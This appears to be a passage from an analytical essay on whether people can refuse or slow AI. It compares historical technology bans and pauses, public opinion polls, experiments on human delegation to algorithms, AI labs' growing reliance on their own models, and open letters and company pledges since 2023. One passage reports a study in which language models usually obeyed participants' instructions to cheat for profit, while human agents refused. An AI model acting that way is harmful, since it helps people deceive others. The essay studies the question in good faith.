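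Korzekwa estimates that safety regulation made American nuclear plants ten times as expensive to build. It also interrupted the learning that had been making them cheaper. Until about 1970, each doubling of total nuclear capacity had cut the cost of a new plant by a constant fraction. If that fraction were 20 per cent, three doublings would cut the cost by about half. When companies built fewer plants they learned less, so nuclear power stayed expensive and they had less reason to build more. Resistance to deploying a technology can therefore slow its development too, which matters for AI because deployment is the stage that ordinary people can most easily obstruct.

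Regulation was not the only cause. American utilities began canceling reactors in the mid-1970s, when demand for electricity was growing more slowly than they had expected. That was several years before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island turned more of the public against nuclear power.

Germany made a clearer choice to abandon nuclear power. After the 2011 Fukushima disaster in Japan, its government closed eight reactors and set dates for closing the rest, and the last three shut down in April 2023. Harrison estimates that protests made the phase-out 10 to 30 percentage points more likely. A rich industrial country gave up a large source of electricity, which shows that people can refuse a technology that works. But Germany's refusal did little to stop the use of nuclear power elsewhere. France, next door, still gets most of its electricity from reactors.

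### Experiments on genes and embryos

Scientists have sometimes stopped their own work. In the summer of 1974, a group of leading biologists published a letter asking colleagues to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms. Researchers complied until February 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume under strict rules. The rules prohibited some experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly pathogenic organisms or DNA containing toxin genes (*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, 2025).

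*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites Asilomar as proof that caution need not hold back progress. It quotes Paul Berg, one of the organizers, who wrote in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments with recombinant DNA in 33 years without harming public health. That may be because the precautions worked or because the experiments were never very dangerous. The pause lasted about seven months, its organizers always meant the research to continue, and few of the scientists had money at stake. Asilomar is good evidence that experts can coordinate a short delay before an industry forms around their work.

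The United States has again restricted some biological research. A 2025 executive order suspended federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research, which can make pathogens more harmful, until officials had written new rules. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), the government has since adopted a policy that prohibits federal support for a defined class of such work. Withdrawing funding is an easy way to refuse a technology, but it does not stop laboratories that have other sources of money.

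Restraint on human reproductive technology has lasted much longer. Scientists announced Dolly the sheep, the first mammal cloned from an adult cell, in 1997, but nobody is known to have cloned a person. Research Money's *Resistance is futile, or is it?* notes that most countries, including Germany, France and Canada, have outlawed human cloning. Many also forbid heritable gene editing, which makes DNA changes that can pass to later generations. *Artificial Intelligence for CRISPR Guide RNA Design* (2025) cites a 2020 survey of 96 countries in which about 70 had bans or moratoriums.

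In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose genes he had edited when they were embryos. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. China enforced the norm against such editing even though its own researcher had taken the lead, which counts against the idea that governments always want to be first. Grace points out that hardly any country pursues genetic modification of people, although it could make countries more competitive and they have not explicitly agreed to abstain.

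Countries may not feel that pressure yet. Any national advantage from edited children would take at least twenty years to appear, far too late to matter to most politicians. The science was also not ready, because nobody could show that editing an embryo was safe. The case is weak evidence that enforcement works, because He Jiankui worked with a small team and the world learned of the births when he and journalists made them public.

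### Weapons

Biological weapons are the clearest case of cheating. The Biological Weapons Convention, opened for signing in 1972 and in force since 1975, bans developing or stockpiling them but provides no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its program, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and the Russian government did not admit the truth until 1992.

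This episode supports McGinnis's objection that countries cannot rely on an agreement they cannot verify. The United States had already renounced biological weapons in 1969, when it had a large nuclear arsenal and its officials saw little military use for them. But AI Impacts notes that no country openly has a biological weapons program today. The convention seems to have stigmatized these weapons but not made them impossible to develop.

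Early attempts to prevent nuclear weapons failed. According to Hatz, the physicist Leó Szilárd tried to keep research on fission secret before anyone had built a bomb, with limited success at best, and Soviet spies later obtained secrets from the American project. In 1946 the American government presented the Baruch Plan to the United Nations, which would have given an international body control of all dangerous nuclear work. The Soviet Union rejected the plan, which it saw as an attempt to lock in American dominance, and tested its own bomb in 1949.

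Stopping the spread of nuclear weapons went much better. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 or 20 countries might have them by 1975. By that year six had tested one and Israel probably had some, and today nine countries have them. In Verfassungsblog, Maas counts roughly 31 to 38 countries that started or considered programs, and most of them gave up. By the late 1950s Sweden was able to build a bomb, but it dropped its program in 1968. Harrison attributes this to cost, public opposition and doubts that a small arsenal would deter anyone. Kazakhstan inherited a large arsenal from the Soviet Union and had given it up by 1995, with American money and technical help.

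Some of the works Hatz reviews argue that the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 became possible only when both superpowers were vulnerable and each saw an advantage in keeping other countries from acquiring nuclear weapons. That makes the treaty a poor model for a ban on superintelligence. The leading powers kept and improved their own weapons while asking others to go without. Non-proliferation is considered a success even with nine nuclear states, but one superintelligence might be enough for a singularity.

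### The cases compared

The table compares these cases. "Defected" covers anyone who went ahead while others held back, whether or not they had promised to stop.

| Case | Advantage forgone | Detecting a breach | How long restraint held | Who defected | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-breaking in England | Cheaper cloth and threshing | Easy | Months in textiles, years for threshing in some counties | Mill owners and farmers | Short, local delay |
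| Nuclear power, United States | Billions of dollars a year | Easy | About 45 years, in part | Other countries kept building | Long slowdown |
| Nuclear power, Germany | A large source of electricity | Easy | Since 2011, completely since 2023 | Neighbors such as France | Prevention in one country so far |
| American supersonic airliner | Speed and prestige, little profit | Easy | Since 1971 | Britain, France, Soviet Union | Prevention in one country so far |
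| Recombinant DNA | A few months of research | Hard | About seven months | Nobody known | Short delay |
| Human cloning and heritable editing | Uncertain medical benefits | Hard | Cloning since 1997, editing until 2018 | He Jiankui | Delay, perhaps prevention of cloning |
| Biological weapons | Doubtful military value | Very hard | Since 1975, but only in public | Soviet Union | Open programs ended, secret work continued |
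| Spread of nuclear weapons | Deterrence and status | Fairly easy | Since the 1960s for most countries | Among others, India, Pakistan and North Korea | Spread slowed |

When a technology offered a large advantage and several countries could obtain it, somebody usually went ahead. Human cloning is the best candidate for a technology that has been prevented worldwide, but it offers governments and companies little. Yet many of the delays were long enough to matter, and a 45-year delay would refute the inevitability claim.

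We can't calculate a success rate from these results, because nobody knows how many attempts there have been. The historical record probably makes restraint look rarer than it is, as Maas explains in Verfassungsblog. People remember terrible new weapons and failed treaties, but a proposal that an official rejected early survives as a footnote or not at all. Even when people find a record of one, they are tempted to conclude that the technology would never have worked anyway.

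Suppose people made 100 serious attempts to stop a technology and 20 succeeded. If records survive for all the failures but only half of the successes, a historian would find 10 successes among 90 cases and put the success rate at 11 per cent instead of 20. Researchers who collect only examples of restraint introduce the opposite error. If they never count the 80 failures, they can't estimate the success rate, however many successes they list. They may also mistake failures for successes when breaches are secret. A list compiled in 1985 could have included the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, even though the Soviet Union was secretly violating it.

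The cases are also too recent to prove that a technology can be prevented for good. AI Impacts notes that most of the evidence concerns pauses of about 50 years, which is useful for thinking about a century but much less so for a thousand years. A ban with a 5.8 per cent chance of collapsing in any year has only a 1 in 20 chance of lasting 50 years, so one ban that has lasted that long is fairly good evidence that its annual risk is lower than 5.8 per cent. Five independent bans that had all lasted 50 years would lower that limit to about 1.2 per cent. At that rate, a ban would still have only a 30 per cent chance of lasting a century. Even this estimate is too favorable if researchers chose the five bans because they had lasted.

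Another weakness of treaties is that members can leave. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) compares the exit terms of past agreements on weapons and the environment. None specifies conditions for ending the whole treaty, and most of the exit terms cover withdrawal by a single state. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

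### How far the record applies to AI

Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, thinks these are the wrong precedents. In his 2023 book *The Coming Wave*, which Harrison discusses, he compares AI with general-purpose technologies such as electricity and printing, which transform whole economies. Societies that tried to keep these technologies out eventually adopted them. The Ottoman Empire had no printing press until 1727, and Japan's rulers shut out foreign influence for almost 300 years.

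Harrison answers that a delay of 300 years is hardly a failure if the aim is to gain time. He also doubts that electricity is a good guide to stopping AI, because individual tinkerers developed it, while a few enormous companies build the leading AI models. Both points are fair, but the Ottomans and the Japanese in Suleyman's examples delayed only their own use of inventions that other people continued to improve. A country that kept AI out in this way would not prevent an intelligence explosion elsewhere.

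AI also offers companies and governments more than any of the technologies in the table. A reader commenting on *Efficacy of AI Activism* objects that none of Harrison's cases involved companies willing to spend tens of billions of dollars on lobbying, or a technology that officials considered uniquely important to national competitiveness. Maas observes that countries found it easier to abandon projects that took many years and had no profitable use until they were finished. AI companies, unlike the builders of a nuclear bomb, can sell each model they build on the way to a superintelligence.

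Partial success in stopping AI may not be enough. AI Impacts points out that the risks of most past technologies grew with the amount that people built. Someone worried about nuclear waste, for example, would consider two plants about twice as bad as one. But if one AI system could endanger the whole world, rules that worked as well as those on nuclear power would still be inadequate.

Other differences favor restraint. AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of the chip supply chain, so a rule could work with few participants. The leading models also need large, expensive data centers, which are easier to find than a biology laboratory. Proposals to limit AI rely on these differences. The regime in *The Closing Window* (2026), for example, would track AI chip production and allow large clusters only in monitored data centers.

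But the same regime would also have to restrict research that makes AI more capable or lets developers spread training across many sites, and inspectors cannot see an algorithm from outside. Korzekwa adds that a data center training a new AI may look much like one updating a search engine. Limits on chips would thus be about as easy to verify as limits on nuclear weapons, but limits on research would be almost as hard to verify as limits on biological weapons.

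Heninger doubts that a banned technology simply moves abroad. He argues that most innovation in an industry happens in one or a few cities, and that these clusters are so hard to build that when regulation destroys one, another country does not usually replace it. He thinks preventing an invention is easier than stopping its spread. Nuclear power partly supports his argument, since countries still building reactors use designs from before 1970. His argument is harder to apply to AI because researchers can work remotely and China already has strong developers.

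The timing of resistance also matters. In 2021 Harvard researchers planned to test equipment in northern Sweden for a geoengineering experiment, without releasing any particles. The Saami Council, which represents the region's Indigenous Saami people, and Swedish environmental groups objected, and about a month later the university's advisory committee put the test on hold. Harrison thinks public pressure was probably the main reason. He adds that universities are more sensitive to it than companies that have already invested heavily, so the best time to protest against AI may have been the 2010s, when universities still did much of the leading research.

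Opponents of geoengineering stopped the work before anyone had used it on a large scale, which is unusual. People more often refuse a technology after it has hurt someone. The Fukushima accident led Germany to give up its reactors, and the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki made the danger of nuclear weapons obvious long before most countries had to decide whether to build their own. Accidents caused by less powerful AI systems might serve as a similar warning. But people would have to refuse a superintelligence before they had seen one, so they would have to trust a forecast.

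## Whether people hand decisions to machines

Most Americans think AI is moving too fast. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports a September 2026 poll of 2,140 adults by the research center AP-NORC, in which 64 per cent held this view and 8 per cent thought AI was developing too slowly. The Pew Research Center asked 5,119 adults a similar question in February, and 63 per cent said AI was advancing too quickly (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026, *Americans and AI 2026*).

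The Pew and AP-NORC results differ more than they appear to, because 16 per cent of people in Pew's survey answered "not sure", while nearly everyone in the AP-NORC poll gave an opinion. Among people with an opinion, 75 per cent said "too quickly" in Pew's survey and 66 per cent in AP-NORC's. In a poll by The Economist and YouGov, the figure was 71 per cent, according to Tech Newsday's *Majority of Americans say AI is moving too fast, poll finds* (2026).

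CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, which covers a September 2026 survey of 2,051 people, reports that Americans want to slow AI development but very few want to stop it. When YouGov (2026) let 1,099 adults choose any words that described their feelings about advances in AI, 54 per cent chose "cautious" and 47 per cent chose "concerned".

Americans' concern about AI also hardly grew between 2023 and 2026, although the models improved enormously. According to Axios' *Most Americans don't want AI doing everything* (2025), the share of Americans more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 37 per cent in 2021 to about half in 2023 and stayed there for two years. It was 52 per cent in June 2026, when the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,488 adults.

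### Bans, standards and superintelligence

Support for a ban depends heavily on the alternative offered. The AI Policy Institute recruited 1,007 likely voters from opt-in internet panels for a June 2026 survey, described in *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of policies, including a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. They also said whether they agreed with some statements presented individually. The table adds an older question about preventing superintelligence, from PC Gamer's *63% of surveyed Americans want government legislation to prevent super intelligent AI*.

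| Proposal | Poll | For (%) | Against (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory safety standards instead of no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 78 | 8 |
| A temporary ban instead of no regulation | AI Policy Institute | 63 | 17 |
| The same ban instead of mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute | 21 | 66 |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show they control it | AI Policy Institute | 82 | 8 |
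| Regulation that aims to prevent superintelligence | PC Gamer | 63 | 16 |

Either 63 or 21 per cent of voters support the same ban, depending on the other options. As a group, they like standards best, then a ban, then no regulation, so a government that offered believable standards would remove most of the demand for a ban. When the institute asked about local data centers, support for banning them similarly fell from 57 to 38 per cent when the alternative was a data center with safety rules instead of one without.

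The 82 per cent who want proof of control may have agreed to more than they realized, because their condition amounts to a permanent ban if nobody ever finds a way to prove that a superintelligence is under control. The question did not mention this possibility or any downsides, and people tend to agree with statements that a pollster reads to them. Delay and prevention are also easily confused. PC Gamer's article describes the same question as being about "delaying" superintelligence and about actively preventing it.

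People can want restraint without expecting it. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, nearly three quarters of Americans supported slow, heavily regulated development, yet a majority expected somebody to build superhuman AI. Americans also have little faith in the institutions that would restrain it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 67 per cent had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, and Gallup (2026) found that only 27 per cent trusted businesses to use it responsibly.

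All these polls are American, and Americans are unusually worried. Faverio and Kikuchi (2026) note in *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence* that concern is lower in many of the 24 other countries where Pew asked the same question in 2025. About half of adults in the United States and Italy were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 16 per cent in South Korea. Pew did not survey China, the country that American officials most often give as a reason not to slow down.

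### Which decisions people would share

Americans accept AI in some tasks far more than in others. In a 2025 survey of about 5,000 adults, the Pew Research Center asked whether AI should play a big role, a small role or no role in various tasks. Majorities accepted at least a small role in forecasting the weather (74 per cent), developing medicines (66 per cent) and identifying suspects in a crime (61 per cent). Only 33 per cent accepted any role in selecting jurors, and 27 per cent in decisions about how to govern the country, where 60 per cent wanted AI to play no role.

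The word "role" is broad enough that people could say yes whether they want officials to use AI to summarize public comments or want a machine to set taxes. The 27 per cent is therefore probably well above the share who would let AI govern, though nobody can tell from this question how far above.

Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports on a March 2026 poll of 1,397 adults. The poll asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans. Even then, only 3 per cent wanted to rely on the AI alone, while 14 per cent wanted only a human and 81 per cent wanted both.

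Using both a doctor and an AI may lead to more mistakes than using the better one alone. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments in *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024). On average, people working with AI did worse than the better of the two did alone, mainly in cases where the AI was better, because people overruled it at the wrong times. If that is also true of scans, most of Quinnipiac's respondents would be accepting a few more mistakes to keep a doctor involved. A hospital might agree to this, but an army or a trading firm would find it harder, because an opponent that removed the human could beat it. Vinge makes the same argument about safety rules.

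In the same poll, 80 per cent of people said they would not take a job in which an AI program was their direct supervisor and assigned their tasks and schedules. They were more divided on the military's use of AI to select targets, which 51 per cent opposed and 36 per cent supported. The question left open whether an officer would approve each target, a detail that might have changed many answers. The youngest adults opposed it by 69 per cent to 24, although they are the most familiar with AI.

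Some of this reluctance is about morality. Weimer (2026) reports in *Americans See AI's Promise. They Just Don't Trust It* that three quarters of 1,604 adults considered AI incapable of ethical decisions. Better benchmark scores might not change their minds.

### Experiments on delegation

Experimenters can give people a machine and see whether they use it, whereas poll respondents have to imagine one. In the classic experiment, described in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked volunteers to forecast how well business students had done, using information from the students' applications. The volunteers could tie their bonus either to a statistical model's forecasts or to a human's. Before choosing, some of them saw a series of the model's forecasts and how each one turned out.

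About two thirds of the volunteers who had not watched the model chose it, compared with only about a quarter of those who had, even though the model was more accurate than people. Seeing human forecasters make mistakes had no comparable effect. The volunteers seem to have expected a machine to be nearly perfect and to have lost confidence quickly when it wasn't.

Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore seemed to find the opposite in *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019). In one of their experiments, about 200 people guessed a stranger's weight from a photograph, received advice and then gave a final answer. Everyone received the same advice, but some thought it came from an algorithm and the rest thought it came from other people. The experimenters measured how far each person moved toward the advice:

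weight on advice = (final answer − first guess) / (advice − first guess).

On average, people moved their guesses 45% of the way toward advice labeled "algorithm" and 30% of the way toward advice labeled "other people". Someone who first guessed 140 pounds and was advised 160 would thus end at 149 with the "algorithm" label and 146 with the "other people" label.

These results are compatible, because Logg's volunteers never saw the algorithm make a mistake. They also kept control of the decision, since each chose how much of the advice to take. In a further experiment, national security professionals discounted the algorithm's advice more than ordinary people did, which made their forecasts less accurate. If officials behave like this in their jobs, they may delegate more slowly than the public.

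People are much more willing to use an algorithm's forecasts when they can adjust them. In a 2018 follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst and his colleagues offered people an imperfect model for predicting students' test scores. About a third used it when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged, compared with about three quarters when they could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentile points. The amount of control mattered little. In another of their experiments, people were as willing to use the model when the limit was 2 points as when it was 10.

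A company that wants people to accept a machine's decisions may only need to let them alter the results slightly. A manager who can move a job applicant up or down one place in an AI's ranking may feel in charge of hiring, although the AI has in practice chosen the shortlist. This is a problem for the claim that the singularity depends on people's willingness to give up power.

Higher stakes, however, make people less willing to hand decisions to machines. In a 2023 study by Ibrahim Filiz and colleagues, people chose between an algorithm and a human expert for tasks ranging from picking a recipe to diagnosing a disease. The algorithm performed better in every case, but people rejected it more often when a mistake would be serious. This fits the polls, in which people accept AI weather forecasts but not AI government.

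*AI Aversion or Appreciation?* (2025), by Xin Qin and colleagues, is the broadest review of this research, combining 163 studies with about 82,000 participants. People preferred AI by an average of 0.27 standard deviations when they thought it was more capable than humans and did not think the decision had to take account of someone's individual circumstances. Otherwise, they preferred humans by 0.50 standard deviations. As AI becomes more capable, reluctance based on its weaknesses will fade, but reluctance based on wanting a person to consider one's case may last longer.

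#### Experiments with chatbots

Older experiments mostly gave people only a number from a statistical model. A chatbot gives reasons in fluent language, and people appear to question it less. In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (2026), Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave gave 1,372 people reasoning puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. Participants could consult an AI assistant or ignore it. The experimenters secretly controlled whether the assistant was right.

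Participants consulted the assistant on more than half of the puzzles. When it was right, their accuracy rose 25 percentage points above that of people without an assistant, and when it was wrong, their accuracy fell 15 points below. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender". They also put people under time pressure and, in a separate experiment, paid them for each right answer and told them how they were doing. Both changed how well people did, but accuracy still rose when the assistant was right and fell when it was wrong. A correct assistant helped more under time pressure because it made up for the lost time.

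People in this experiment accepted an AI's answers to puzzles when they had very little to lose if the answers were wrong. None of them decided to give up power. But the result suggests that laws requiring a person to check an AI's decision may offer little protection, because a person who checks it by reading the AI's explanation may approve nearly everything.

Delegation can also attract people who want to avoid blame. In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence Can Increase Dishonest Behaviour* (2025), Nils Köbis and colleagues paid people according to the die rolls they reported, which made lying profitable. About 95 per cent were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they told a machine whether to aim for accuracy or profit and let it decide how, only 12 to 16 per cent were honest.

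Köbis and colleagues then compared how people and language models respond to dishonest instructions. Human agents usually refused to cheat fully when a participant told them to, even though they would have earned more by obeying. Leading language models from 2024 usually complied. Kulveit and colleagues fear similar compliance on a larger scale when rulers no longer need human soldiers. Developers can train models to refuse such instructions, but then developers decide which orders the machines refuse.

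### How much work laboratories delegate

The delegation that matters most for an intelligence explosion happens inside AI companies. In October 2024, Google's chief executive said that AI wrote more than a quarter of the company's new code and that engineers then reviewed it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that Claude, the company's AI model, wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged into its software in May 2026. A headline in The Decoder, *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, gives a higher figure.

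AI can write a large share of a company's code even when the engineers write as much as before. If they write 100 lines a day and AI adds 400 more, AI writes 80 per cent of the code. Lines of code also vary in importance. An engineer who decides in one sentence what a program should do has kept the most important decision, even if AI writes the entire program.

Delegating a task to AI creates pressure to delegate checking it too. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, human review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic because Claude produces so much code. The company could accept the delay, hire more reviewers or let AI review more of the code. Competition favors the last option because it is the fastest and cheapest.

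In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development as of August, up from under 1 per cent in February. At this level, which Anthropic labels AL4, Claude leads the work and people supervise. Anthropic acknowledges that its own models made the ratings. The models may overrate work that resembles their own or misidentify who made the important decisions, and outsiders cannot repeat the exercise.

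Even if the figure is too high by half, the change in six months is striking. But an AI that "leads" work under supervision is still far from working without permission. Anthropic describes one possible future in which AI makes companies vastly more productive while people keep control of their direction, and another in which AI improves itself fully. According to The Decoder, Anthropic places itself on the path to the first. OpenAI says something similar about its "automated research intern", a system for well-defined tasks that take a skilled researcher a few days. In *Research acceleration*, it writes that "people still set our research priorities".

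Anthropic's customers have not moved steadily toward delegation. Axios' *Anthropic's "index" tracks AI economy* (2025) reports that in the company's first study, people collaborated with Claude in 57 per cent of its use and delegated tasks to it in 43 per cent. Delegation overtook collaboration in the September 2025 study, but by November collaboration was ahead again, at 52 per cent to 45. Businesses that build Claude into their own software delegate far more, and about three quarters of their use in 2025 was automated. Anthropic (2026) says it gets its recent measures by asking Claude about anonymized transcripts, so these figures have the same weakness as the 26 per cent figure.

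### Companies and governments

Most companies have delegated much less. The US Census Bureau regularly asks firms whether they use AI in any business function. In *Preparing workers for an uncertain AI future* (2026), the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reports that the share saying yes rose from 18 to 22 per cent in eight months. The share also depends on how the question is worded. Until late 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services, and in August 2025 fewer than 10 per cent of firms said yes.

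The survey counts firms that use AI but doesn't measure how many decisions they hand to it, so a bakery that writes advertisements with a chatbot counts as much as a bank that lets AI approve loans. If 22 per cent of firms report using AI, the other 78 per cent either refuse it, haven't got around to it or don't know that their software contains it. Only the refusals would be evidence that the singularity depends on people's consent, and the survey's main question does not separate them from the other cases.

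A few governments have given AI systems official titles. In September 2025 the Albanian prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as a minister and said it would take over decisions on public contracts to end corruption. The presidential decree made Rama himself responsible for setting up and running it, so a human legally kept the power. The people who control such a system could still be corrupt. That December, prosecutors had the director of the agency that developed Diella put under house arrest on suspicion of rigging contracts.

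The United Arab Emirates announced that an AI system would be an advisory member of its cabinet from January 2026. An adviser cannot pass laws, but ministers who come to rely on it may, like Shaw and Nave's volunteers, rarely disagree with an AI's advice, so an AI system's formal role is a poor guide to how much power it has. A government could also delegate far more without an announcement, by letting software decide who receives benefits or which taxpayers to investigate.

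### Decisions that the law keeps for people

Several laws forbid delegating decisions entirely to machines. In 2026 California banned employers from relying on AI alone to fire workers, a year after its governor vetoed a broader bill. Employers may still use AI to monitor staff and recommend whom to dismiss. A person must take part in the decision, but can accept the AI's recommendation.

Since 2018, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation has given people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. A German credit agency argued that it only calculated scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's highest court ruled that the score itself counts as an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, even though the bank formally makes the final decision.

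The EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to select staff. Developers must design them so that a person can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output and stop them. The Act also requires overseers to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. When a system identifies someone from their face or other physical traits, two people must generally confirm the match before anyone acts on it. But lawmakers have postponed the high-risk rules, which will now apply from December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

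The most serious decision that governments have reserved for humans is the use of nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control of it. Their statement is good evidence that rivals can agree to limit what they delegate to machines, even while they compete over AI. But it was easy to make, because neither leader wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. The statement is not a treaty and includes no inspections. It also does not cover the systems that warn a president of an attack, and a president with ten minutes to respond might have little choice but to believe the warning.

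These rules protect particular decisions once the AI exists. None of them limits how intelligent a system may be or stops a company from letting an AI design its own successor.

### What the gap between words and behavior means

Americans use AI even though they tell pollsters they dislike it. Gottfried and colleagues found that 49 per cent of adults used chatbots in February 2026, compared with 33 per cent in 2024, although Pew had changed the question. Twenty per cent had asked one for medical advice. In Quinnipiac's poll, 51 per cent had used AI for research, but only 21 per cent trusted its information most or almost all of the time.

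People who use AI but want it restricted are not necessarily hypocrites. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* describes an October 2026 survey in which 57 per cent of Americans considered AI bad for society and 50 per cent considered it good for them personally. At least 7 per cent must therefore believe both, and the true share is probably larger. Such a person gains nothing by giving up AI alone, because everyone else would keep using it. They can sensibly use a chatbot and vote for a law that would restrict it, just as a driver can support limits on exhaust fumes.

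So the behavior of individual users is weak evidence that the public would reject a collective limit, and the polls are weak evidence that it would accept one, since hardly any of them mention what people would have to give up. Some of the 64 per cent who think AI is moving too fast would presumably object to a law that took away a tool they use every day.

People's behavior also shows signs of reluctance. According to Labow, only 10 per cent of adults had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for in the 2026 elections, though twice as many had used or planned to use it to learn about a candidate or issue. Few Americans have formed the attachments that Jedlička expects will lead people to defend AI, since only 10 per cent use chatbots for emotional support and 4 per cent for companionship.

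People have mostly delegated work they can take back. A person who asks AI to draft a letter can rewrite it, and a company that dislikes its AI supplier can cancel the contract. In *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026), Anthropic examined the actions its models took through other software and judged that only 0.8 per cent were irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. New users of its programming tool let it act without approving each step in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users did so in over 40 per cent. But the experienced users also interrupted it more often. They had moved from approving every step to watching for trouble, as people usually do with a colleague they trust.

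Whether someone has given up power depends on how much of a burden it would be to take a task back, and that burden can grow without any new decision. In February 2026 METR reported trouble with an experiment that required programmers to do some of their tasks without AI. Between 30 and 50 per cent of them said they were holding back tasks because they did not want to do them unaided. They could still have chosen to do the work that way, but they no longer wanted to.

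Skills can decline as well. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar set of tools, half of them with AI assistance (*How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, 2026). The assisted group then averaged 50 per cent on a test, while the others averaged 67 per cent. A company that trains its staff this way for ten years may keep the legal right to switch off its AI but have too few people able to do its work. The gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues fear could begin this way, although a 17-point difference on one test is far from showing that it has.

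The research that Claude leads at Anthropic is still revocable in this sense. The company employs people who did all of it a year ago, and it can turn the models off. It holds back because it fears that competitors would not do the same. This reason for delegating has little to do with trust in machines, and the surveys and experiments barely address it because almost none of them put people in competition with each other.

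## Attempts to slow AI since 2023

Since March 2023 people have tried to slow AI, first with open letters and later with training pauses, laws and campaigns against data centers. If Vinge is right, these attempts will probably fail or hold back only one company or country while its rivals carry on. But if the consent claim is right, an attempt with enough authority behind it should slow the leading developers as a group.

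### Open letters

In March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute published a letter that called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The letter called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for a government moratorium if the laboratories did not act quickly. More than 30,000 people eventually signed. No leading laboratory announced such a pause, and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, one of the best-known signatories, announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later. Signing the letter and starting the company can be consistent, because in the two-power game a player who would prefer mutual restraint still builds if it expects the other to build.

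The institute asked for much more in October 2025, when its new statement called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and there was "strong public buy-in". It had over 50,000 signatures when the AI Safety Newsletter reported on it, but no country has adopted the ban. The statement did not explain how to measure public buy-in, or how a developer would know that its next model was a superintelligence.

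On July 28, 2026, 1,134 employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the next letter, "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. They asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed "to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not call for a stop or a pause. They argued that no company or country can slow development alone, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

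Fortune (2026) describes the letter's wording as careful and slightly vague. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, Zvi Mowshowitz endorses the request but stresses that it prepares for future coordination and would not change the pace of AI development now. He thinks the letter is mainly valuable as evidence of what the signatories believe. In his reading, many employees expect automated research to accelerate soon and are terrified of what might follow.

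The 2026 letter had signatories more closely involved in building AI than the 2023 letter did, but it made a weaker request. The 2023 letter asked laboratories to do something they could have done immediately, while the 2026 letter asked a government for equipment that would let somebody slow AI later. The later request may be more realistic, because a laboratory that can't check on its rivals has little reason to trust a joint pause. But the signatories gave up nothing by making it, and they could continue building the systems that worried them. Resigning together would have been a stronger form of refusal. A laboratory can replace one researcher who resigns, as Jacob Coxon did from Anthropic in September 2026, but it would struggle to replace several hundred at once.

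The day after the letter appeared, Altman said he had discussed the "need" to slow AI development. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) concluded that the industry's leaders were coming to agree that a slowdown might soon be necessary, but that none could risk slowing down alone.

### Company promises and pauses

In its Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in 2023, Anthropic promised to pause development if its safeguards fell behind what its models could do, even if no other developer paused. In February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and dropped this pledge. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

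This is some of the best evidence for Vinge's argument. A company founded by people worried about AI made a unilateral promise, then withdrew it because a rival might gain. The revised policy still allows a company that is far ahead to pause, but that exception doesn't apply in a close race, when the pressure to cut corners is greatest.

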